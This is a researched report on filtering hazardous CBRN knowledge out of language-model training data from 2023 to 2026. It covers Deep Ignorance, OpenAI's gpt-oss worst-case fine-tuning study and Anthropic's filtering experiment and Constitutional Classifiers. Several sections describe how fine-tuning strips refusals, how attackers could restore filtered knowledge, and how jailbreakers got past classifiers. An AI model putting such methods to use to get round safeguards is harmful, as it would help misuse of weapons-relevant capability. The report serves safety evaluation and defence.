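# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of released AI models, 2023–2026: who has done it and what it achieved

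## How hazardous knowledge is filtered and how the effect is measured

Some developers of large language models try to keep dangerous technical knowledge, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, out of the models they release. They usually do this by removing text on those subjects from the training data. A model that never learned how to make a weapon should be of little use to someone who wants to make one, even if that person gets past every other safeguard. Between 2023 and 2026, several companies said they had filtered their data this way, and a few research groups trained models from scratch to measure the effect.

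A language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, largely determines their values. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The model learns facts from the text in this way because predicting virology papers well requires some knowledge of virology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Deep Ignorance* is the source of much of the public detail on filtering, pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents. They then used a further 50 billion tokens for midtraining (also known as annealing), a shorter stage that uses higher-quality or specialised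 data. About 30% of their midtraining data was academic text.

### Where a developer can step in

Before training, a developer can filter the data by removing chosen documents, or downsample it by reducing the amount of material on a subject. After pretraining, the developer can try unlearning, which changes the model so that it loses, or appears to lose, the chosen knowledge. The remaining safeguards act when someone uses the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, to screen prompts and answers.

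Refusal training and classifiers leave hazardous knowledge in the model. That may be tolerable when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because it can monitor traffic, tighten screening and cut off users. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The classifiers stay on the developer's servers, and no one can recall the downloaded copies. Further training can also remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used it to bring an OpenAI model's refusal rate close to zero while keeping its abilities intact. Refusal tests on the released version of an open-weight model therefore don't measure the risk from a determined attacker, who will use a modified version.

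Earlier attempts to build sturdier safeguards into finished models did not last either. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) consistently undid them. They cite one explanation from earlier work, that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's surface behavior and leaves its underlying abilities intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. A filtered model has no underlying knowledge of the subject to recover, so an attacker has to teach it, which takes good data and some expertise as well as computing time.

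In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) preferred unlearning to filtering for models behind an API (a developer-run connection to the model), partly because users could restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. They conceded that their own unlearning method did not stop relearning in open models. Even a perfect filter would not block in-context information, the material a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool brings in. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use a hazardous passage supplied this way. They add that the model may offer limited help in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could find the passage directly.

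### The steps of a filter

Filtering starts with defining which knowledge is hazardous. This is difficult because much of the relevant science is dual-use, so the same virology is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology into three tiers and proposes removing only the narrowest from training data. That tier includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Dual-use research would stay available to verified scientists, and everything else would stay open to all.

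The next step is to collect labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 scientific papers that biosecurity specialists had marked as related to hazards and 66,360 papers on general biology. Because web text differs from scientific papers, they had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and used another to label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they generated them with a language model, as they describe in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The classifier that scored best on those synthetic documents gave disappointing results when they used it as a second stage on real data. They suspect that the synthetic documents did not resemble the real ones closely enough.

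The filter then scores every document. Running a large model over hundreds of millions of documents takes too much compute, so the scoring usually has to rely on lighter methods. O'Brien and colleagues first searched the text for 6,178 blocklisted terms and let through any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the corpus. A small classifier scored the rest. The most compute-intensive version of this pipeline added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

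Developers set a threshold score above which the classifier's results lead to a document being removed, and that threshold means little for any other classifier. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 5% of their midtraining documents with a threshold of 0.0105, and 2% with the same classifier and a threshold of 0.5. They also tried removing every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents.

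The last steps are to remove the flagged documents and replace the lost tokens. Replacing them matters more for measuring the filter's effect than for safety, because a model trained on less text might do worse on everything, and a drop in its hazardous knowledge would then not show that the filter had worked. Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining data. In one version, they also filled the midtraining gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

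### Recall, precision and the price of rarity

Three figures describe how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a document raises recall but usually lowers precision.

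A hypothetical example shows why the last two figures can look so different. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 (1 in 10,000) are hazardous, and the filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 98,990,100 |

The filter removes 9,500 hazardous documents and about a million harmless ones, and misses 500 hazardous documents. Its precision is under 1%, even though it catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes only about 1% of the corpus. A filter for weapons biology makes its mistakes mostly in biology, so losing these harmless documents matters more than losing the same number spread evenly over the web, which would have little effect.

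The 500 survivors need similar care. Recall counts documents, and what matters in the end is facts. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the filter misses each with a 5% chance, independently, the odds are about 64% that at least one copy gets through. (A model may not learn much from a single copy, and real misses are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a warning against reading 95% recall as 95% ignorance.)

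Precision also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the test set. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had 98% recall on their two test sets, with precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. About 36% of the documents in the second set were hazardous. The expected share on the open web is far lower, so the blocklist would have much lower precision there.

### Tests of knowledge and tests of refusal

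Because a public exam on building a weapon would help people build one, researchers test proxy knowledge, which is related to the hazard but safe to publish. The most common test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; an earlier draft had 4,157. Li and colleagues had specialists write questions on precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. To check the proxy, they tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Scores on these were close to those on the public questions, which reasonably supports the proxy, though the trial was small.

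By their account, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not make it dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. The multiple-choice format also makes the scores a less reliable measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, where guessing scores 25%, and that three language models could all answer 32% of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. They removed those items for their own tests, and also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. However, they built the filter from the same collection of papers that supplied the exam questions, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is.

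The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work, because its questions test the practical know-how needed to work out why an experiment failed. It uses images as well as text and, according to Marshall and colleagues, compares models with human experts. Even if a model beats those experts, its score doesn't show whether a novice could complete a whole project with its help.

ProtocolQA measures whether a model can find and fix mistakes in written laboratory protocols. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests for usefulness in biological research, and contains nothing specific to weapons. OpenAI uses it as a proxy for how well a model could help an attacker fix a failing procedure. A filter that removes only weapons text might not change the score, and one that lowered it would also make the model less useful to ordinary biologists.

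None of these tests covers obtaining materials, doing hands-on work or avoiding detection. Trials with people provide more direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one.

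BioTIER instead measures refusal. Of its 542 prompts, a model should refuse 398 for general users and answer 144. The scoring records only whether the response contains the substance of what the user asked for, not whether it is accurate. On a prompt it should refuse, a model therefore fails if it invents a confident answer and passes if it declines, regardless of how much it knows. The test doesn't cover jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), languages other than English or long conversations.

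A test of what filtering achieved has to remove refusals first, because refusal scores can change without any change in knowledge, and refusals can lower scores on knowledge tests. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on one Google model some weeks later, its score on the prompts it should refuse had risen by 28 points. Nearly all of its refusals now came from the service around the model, whereas none had before. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's released model scored zero on a set of free-response biology questions because it refused them, a result that could be mistaken for ignorance.

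### The retained score

A raw score on a four-option test misleads because guessing alone earns 25%. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a ratio, the retained score:

retained score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

If an unfiltered model scored 65% and an otherwise identical filtered model scored 45% on a test where guessing scores 25%, the filtered model would retain (45 − 25) / (65 − 25), or half, of the above-chance accuracy. A retained score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. A successful filter would give a score well below 1 on hazardous subjects and close to 1 on everything else.

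The ratio becomes unstable when the unfiltered model scores only slightly above chance. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so an error of one point in the filtered model's accuracy changes the ratio by more than 11 percentage points. Because a large relative reduction can reflect a small absolute one, readers need both accuracies to interpret the ratio.

### Grades of evidence

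Claims about filtering differ a good deal in how much stands behind them. Roughly in order of strength, the evidence comes in these grades:

1. A bare statement that the developer filtered its data. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.
2. A described method, with the target, the classifier, the threshold or the share removed. Others can criticise it and perhaps copy it, but a description does not show that the model lacks anything.
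3. A comparison with a matched unfiltered model, one that trained in the same way on unfiltered data. Only this isolates what the filter did.
4. A test under adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone trains the model further in order to restore or increase the harmful capability. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning.
5. A test by outsiders, who choose their own questions and attacks. Open weights make this easier, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by the non-profit that led the experiments, invites people to attack the released models.

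A stronger grade does not always include the weaker ones. Adversarial fine-tuning without a matched model can show how capable a release might become after an attack, but not whether the filter made any difference. A matched comparison without fine-tuning can show the filter's effect, but it tests an open-weight model only as released, and an attacker has no reason to leave it that way. Any attack that fails sets only a lower limit on what a better one could recover, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own.

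## OpenAI's gpt-oss: filtered data and worst-case fine-tuning tests

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allows anyone to use and modify them. It had filtered CBRN material out of their pretraining data. Before the release, its researchers tried to estimate what an attacker might get out of the larger model by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI published a good deal about the fine-tuning but very little about the filter, so outsiders know fairly well how capable the larger model is in biology but much less about whether filtering reduced that capability.

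### What OpenAI disclosed about the data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filter in one sentence. The company trained the models on trillions of tokens of text, focusing on science, coding and general knowledge. It filtered this text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024.

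Wallace and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuning study, add that OpenAI downsampled several biology datasets, which they do not name, by a factor of about two. A figure caption in their paper says gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. That is a stronger claim, because halving several datasets halves the total only if the other biology data shrank too.

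OpenAI did not disclose how much text it removed, the filter's recall or precision, or whether the filter was a word list, a classifier or both. It referred readers to the GPT-4o system card for a description. O'Brien and colleagues published nearly all of these details for their own filter, so such disclosure is feasible.

Downsampling should have a weaker effect than filtering, because the model can still learn any fact that many documents repeat. If a fact appears in 20 documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of removing every copy is about one in a million. But downsampling could weaken a model's knowledge of rare facts, which may appear only once or twice.

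### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing time. Such an attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models. It relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well.

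The worst-case fine-tuning tests covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms. The researchers left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and further fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it close. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level but had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached it.

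For the biology test, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then trained it to search the web and to do better on biology tasks, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They did not train it on the text that the filter had removed. They list this as a limitation of the study, noting that more pretraining on those documents might raise the model's capabilities further than their method did.

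This is the study's most important gap for judging what the filter achieved. The obvious way to defeat a data filter is to supply the missing data, and the assumed attacker could probably afford to. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, itself a seven-figure sum. Further pretraining on a modest collection of biology papers would cost a small fraction of that. Finding the right papers would be harder, since OpenAI has not published a list of what it removed.

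### The biology scores

The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used four main tests of their own:

- A multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by working in a field and seldom write down.
- Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, which a language model grades against experts' answers.
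- A short-answer version of ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols.
- TroubleshootingBench, a new test on errors in protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

Wallace and colleagues report the following scores, here in percent and rounded. The three Chinese models had no web access in these tests.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
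|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68 | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67 | 63 | 23 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed, with browsing and extra biology training | 76 | 72 | 28 | 26 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 75–77 | 72 | 39 | 32 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 69 | 74 | 24 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 75 | 67 | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 68 | 77 | 22 | 17 |
| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36 |

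(The range for o3 on tacit knowledge reflects a disagreement. In the text of their paper, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while OpenAI names o3 as the best performer. The expert figures also differ in kind. The 80 is the score of the experts' most common answers, for example, and the 36 is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.)

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On the long-form questions, the score rose from zero to 63% once the model stopped refusing. Browsing added about four points, and the extra biology training added about five more. On the other three tests, the extra training added less than three points. Some tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so gains of that size may be noise.

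The small gain from biology training may reflect how much training gpt-oss had already received, rather than the filter, because fine-tuning also helped little with hacking, which a CBRN filter does not target. The model fine-tuned for cybersecurity scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking challenges, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a whole network unaided. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before this fine-tuning, and they did not expect dramatic shifts from more of it.

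The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what attackers could do with those models. This bias makes the comparison cautious as a basis for OpenAI's release decision, because it overstates what gpt-oss would add. If an unmodified Qwen3 matches a fine-tuned gpt-oss on some tests, a fine-tuned Qwen3 would presumably do at least as well, and releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little that they could not already get. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group accepted that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either domain.

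This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what is already available. It would hold equally well if OpenAI had not filtered anything. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

### SecureBio's tests before release

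SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology, also tested the model before its release. Four of its tests were question sets: the VCT on virology, one on human pathogens, one on molecular biology, and World-Class Bio, whose questions only a few specialists could answer. Wallace and colleagues report that, averaged over the four sets, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. For R1 with browsing, they used Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3, which came out after it had finished.

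On three of the question sets, Wallace and colleagues report these scores, again in percent and rounded:

| | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed, no browsing | 49 | 48 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b with browsing and extra biology training | 54 | 49 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 44 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek R1 with browsing | 51 | 44 | 43 |
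| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 49 | 48 | 55 |

The rows without browsing are the most informative about the filter, because a model that can search the web can look up whatever its training left out. Without web access, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 on all three tests, and by 15 points on World-Class Bio, where rare knowledge should matter most. This comparison doesn't measure the filter's effect, because the two models differ in too many other ways and a test of niche biology may not cover the documents that a weapons filter removes. Still, gpt-oss had knowledge of advanced biology despite the filter and the downsampling.

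SecureBio went beyond question sets by having the model carry out tasks as an agent and having experts probe it by hand. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better on these broader tests than DeepSeek R1 without fine-tuning, but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

OpenAI's closed models have since scored well above these levels. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model scored 68% on World-Class Bio and beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the service's screening of biological content switched off. A downloaded copy of gpt-oss doesn't have that safeguard.

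### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. The changes included adding training data on debugging protocols, building TroubleshootingBench and updating an old virology test.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table of what OpenAI implemented adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

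The sixth concerned the meaning of "High", for which METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and a justification for them. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how far either model was from the "High" threshold.

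ProtocolQA seems to matter a good deal. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four established biology tests except ProtocolQA. (On tacit knowledge, o3 scores below the experts' consensus score of 80% but above the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile.) An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran the models again. If these models stay below "High" because they are weak at the general laboratory skill ProtocolQA tests, the filter probably has little to do with their rating.

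METR's endorsement has limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI limited the recommendations to those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and its task excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One excluded case it mentions is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. Such a company could, without meaning any harm, restore much of the knowledge a filter had removed, and anyone could then download the result.

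### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI's only published evidence of how its data decisions affected gpt-oss is a comparison with o4-mini. The two models are close on general tests. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini scored 80.1% and 81.4% respectively on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 97.9% and 99.5% on a mathematics competition. OpenAI had downsampled biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. They removed its refusals in the same way and ran the biology tests on both models. The scores were similar, and gpt-oss was no worse in biology than its general ability would predict.

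They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", although they had set out to examine the downsampling. They don't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filter. If it had, neither model was trained on the filtered documents, so comparing the two can't show how much those documents would have added. If it hadn't, gpt-oss performed comparably despite both the filter and the downsampling, which would be discouraging for both methods. Settling the question would require a matched model trained without the filter, and OpenAI didn't report one.

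Even as a test of downsampling, the comparison is loose, because the models differ in more than their biology data. gpt-oss appears to know fewer facts in general. Without web access, it answered 16.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 23.4% for o4-mini. On PersonQA, which asks about people, the scores were 29.8% and 35.6%. OpenAI attributes the gap to gpt-oss being a smaller model. The gap could support the null result, since a model that generally knows less still performed comparably in biology. But it could equally mean that the biology tests reward reasoning more than recall, which would make them poor at detecting missing facts.

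Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that attackers may gain little by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology. This makes sense for the downsampled material, because if halving it barely weakened the model, restoring it should not help much. The same reasoning does not apply to the documents that the CBRN filter removed completely, and the researchers acknowledge among their limitations that restoring those might help.

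Halving some of the biology data did not noticeably lower scores on tests that mostly cover ordinary laboratory work and general biology. The CBRN filter may have removed a small body of hazardous detail that these tests don't cover, or it may have removed almost nothing of value to an attacker. The published scores are consistent with either. On the long-form questions, which come closest to the hazard, gpt-oss scored 63% without browsing. The filter clearly left the model with knowledge of the subject, though an unfiltered version might have scored higher.

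OpenAI could have trained a second, unfiltered copy of gpt-oss-20b to measure the effect of filtering. It says this model took almost ten times less computing time to train than the larger gpt-oss-120b. Other researchers have compared matched filtered and unfiltered versions of even smaller models, and some found large effects.

### Doubts about whether the filter worked

In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that he could see no biology task on which gpt-oss was substantially worse than it should have been. Virology bothered him most, because a filter aimed at biological weapons ought to remove a lot of virology text, and he had hoped for a much lower score on the VCT. OpenAI's own virology test used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, and every model tested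 scored above the human average of 40%.

Greenblatt guessed that the filter did very little, but gave about a 40% chance that it had a big effect. He put the chance that people would later judge that gpt-oss had met OpenAI's standard for "High" at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He did not accept that OpenAI's tests ruled this out for gpt-oss. He tentatively supported the release anyway because he thought it would prevent more deaths over the longer term than it caused, although he estimated that it might lead to roughly 2,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism.

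One commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned the assumption that gpt-oss was as capable as o4-mini. The commenter thought OpenAI had tuned the model heavily towards well-known benchmarks, and that it did worse on private or unusual ones. Greenblatt found this plausible. It would complicate the comparison with o4-mini, because a model's expected biology score depends on its general ability. If gpt-oss's general scores overstate its ability, then matching o4-mini in biology is better than expected, which makes any effect of the downsampling even harder to see. But if the tuning also inflated the biology scores, the inflation could mask a real loss of knowledge.

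Replying to the post, Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that filtering was part of its safety measures. He said it was hard to draw strong conclusions about how well the filter worked, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much effort went into it, how much data it removed or how sophisticated it was. He thought a company could share far more than this without revealing trade secrets. Although he studied data filtering, he had not known that OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o, and he found it interesting that the company was still using the same filters a year later.

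## Anthropic: a positive filtering experiment and a decision not to rely on it

Two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, researchers at Anthropic published the kind of comparison that OpenAI had left out, between models trained with and without CBRN text. Filtering cut the model's above-chance score on WMDP by a third and did no clear damage elsewhere. In early 2026, however, an Anthropic employee publicly explained why the company had decided not to rely on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic has also disclosed that it removed some hazardous data from at least one released model. These positions conflict less than they seem to, mostly because the measured effect was small.

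### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of deciding whether a document was harmful:

- A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- A large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that set out what counts as harmful CBRN content.
- A comparison between an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one, the document was probably harmful.
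- FastText, a simple and very cheap program that learns which words and word pairs are typical of harmful documents.
- A list of names connected with CBRN weapons, which scored a document by how densely those names appeared in it.

To compare them, the researchers needed documents with known labels. For the harmless ones, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For the harmful ones, they had a version of the same model without refusal training answer questions from WMDP. They then calculated an F1 score for every classifier except the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. F1 combines precision and recall:

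F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers used the small model because running the large one over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

These scores probably overstate the classifiers' performance. A language model's answers to exam questions are much tidier than web text. F1, like precision, would be much lower on a real corpus, where hazardous text is rare. Because the harmful examples came from WMDP questions, the researchers chose a classifier partly for how well it recognised the material they would later test the models on.

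Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents that the filter had flagged in the real corpus, and found that those documents contained the kind of content they wanted to remove. This checks the filter's precision but can't show how much hazardous text it missed.

### The paired models

The researchers pretrained models from scratch in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP. For harmless abilities, they used MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, a mathematics test, and samples of code and prose. They scored code and prose by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and converted it so that higher was better:

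score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

A filtered model whose perplexity was 1% worse would therefore score 0.99, and one that had lost nothing would score 1.

The researchers tested three filters at a range of thresholds. The first used only the small classifier. The second also removed documents flagged using the list of names, which brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of them. The third added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step and did worst. Models trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

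This surprised the researchers, since the large model had the best F1 score. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, they suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from examples. The filter's design may also be a reason. If the second step only re-checked documents that the small classifier had flagged, it could only let some of them back in, and each harmful document let back in by mistake would lower recall. That could explain a filter having no effect but not a rise in the WMDP score, which may just be noise.

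The researchers chose the small classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. This reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a stated error of 0.4 points, and did not significantly lower any of the scores on harmless tasks. The mathematics results were noisier: filtering appeared to hurt at some thresholds and help at others. A CBRN filter has little reason to affect mathematics, so these swings show roughly how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the filter.

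### A small drop from a low score

The retained score follows from the two accuracies:

retained score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% relative reduction. If the errors on the two accuracies are independent, the retained score is between roughly 0.61 and 0.72, so the filter did have an effect on this test.

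A simple calculation helps show how little was at stake. If a language model either can answer a question or guesses at random among the four options, the share of questions it can answer without guessing is (accuracy − 25) / 75, where accuracy is a percentage.

| | Accuracy | Points above chance | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 33.7% | 8.7 | 11.6% |
| Filtered model | 30.8% | 5.8 | 7.7% |

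On this estimate, the unfiltered model knew about one answer in nine and the filtered model about one in thirteen. Even the unfiltered model's knowledge would be of little use to an attacker. Real models don't fit the assumption exactly, because they can exploit clues in the answer options, such as their length. A change of a few points could therefore partly reflect how a model handles multiple-choice questions.

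Chen and colleagues describe the model in the experiment as medium-sized, but they don't report its number of parameters or the share of data removed. It's hard to say what the same filter would do to a commercial model. A larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that slip through, or work out missing facts from its general knowledge of biology. But the filter could also keep it from learning much more hazardous knowledge, including rare details that a small model wouldn't learn even from unfiltered data.

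The reassuring results on harmless abilities have a similar weakness. The researchers report them only relative to the unfiltered model, so readers can't tell how well that model performed in chemistry and biology. If it performed poorly, an overly broad filter had little to damage. Performance in these subjects did suffer most when the researchers filtered too aggressively. MMLU also tests mostly textbook science, so it could miss the loss of advanced virology or toxicology, which a CBRN filter is more likely to remove by mistake.

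Anthropic's researchers did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed. They left that to future work, along with how much a well-chosen prompt could restore. O'Brien and colleagues ran a fine-tuning test of this kind at around the same time, with up to 300 million tokens of training. The lack of a fine-tuning test matters less for Anthropic than it would for OpenAI's open-weight models, because Anthropic keeps its weights private and an attacker would have to steal them before fine-tuning them.

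### Wei's reasons for preferring classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, described the company's thinking in a post on X in early 2026. He granted that filtering, if it worked, would remain effective even if someone jailbroke the model or stole its weights. Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't "the right fit".

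One reason was that removing only information directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Wei gave no figures, but this is consistent with the August experiment, in which the 33% reduction amounted to 2.9 points.

Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei accepted that more research might have improved them, but he thought success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify this loss.

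Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools and depend less on what they learned in training. He said Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" as well, but that did not give it enough assurance. It isn't clear whether he meant examples that teach a model to do research or the material that a model finds. This objection is more basic than the other two because a better classifier would not resolve it. Its seriousness depends on how much of the hazard lies in knowledge that is hard to find or piece together through search. Wei did not say whether Anthropic had measured that.

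Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that screen prompts and answers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Wei argued that they provide strong protection, adapt to different threats and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had provided some evidence for this. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

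When the researchers updated their classifier by training a new one on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, although deployment could take days. By contrast, a developer may have to pretrain the model again to correct a mistake in a pretraining filter.

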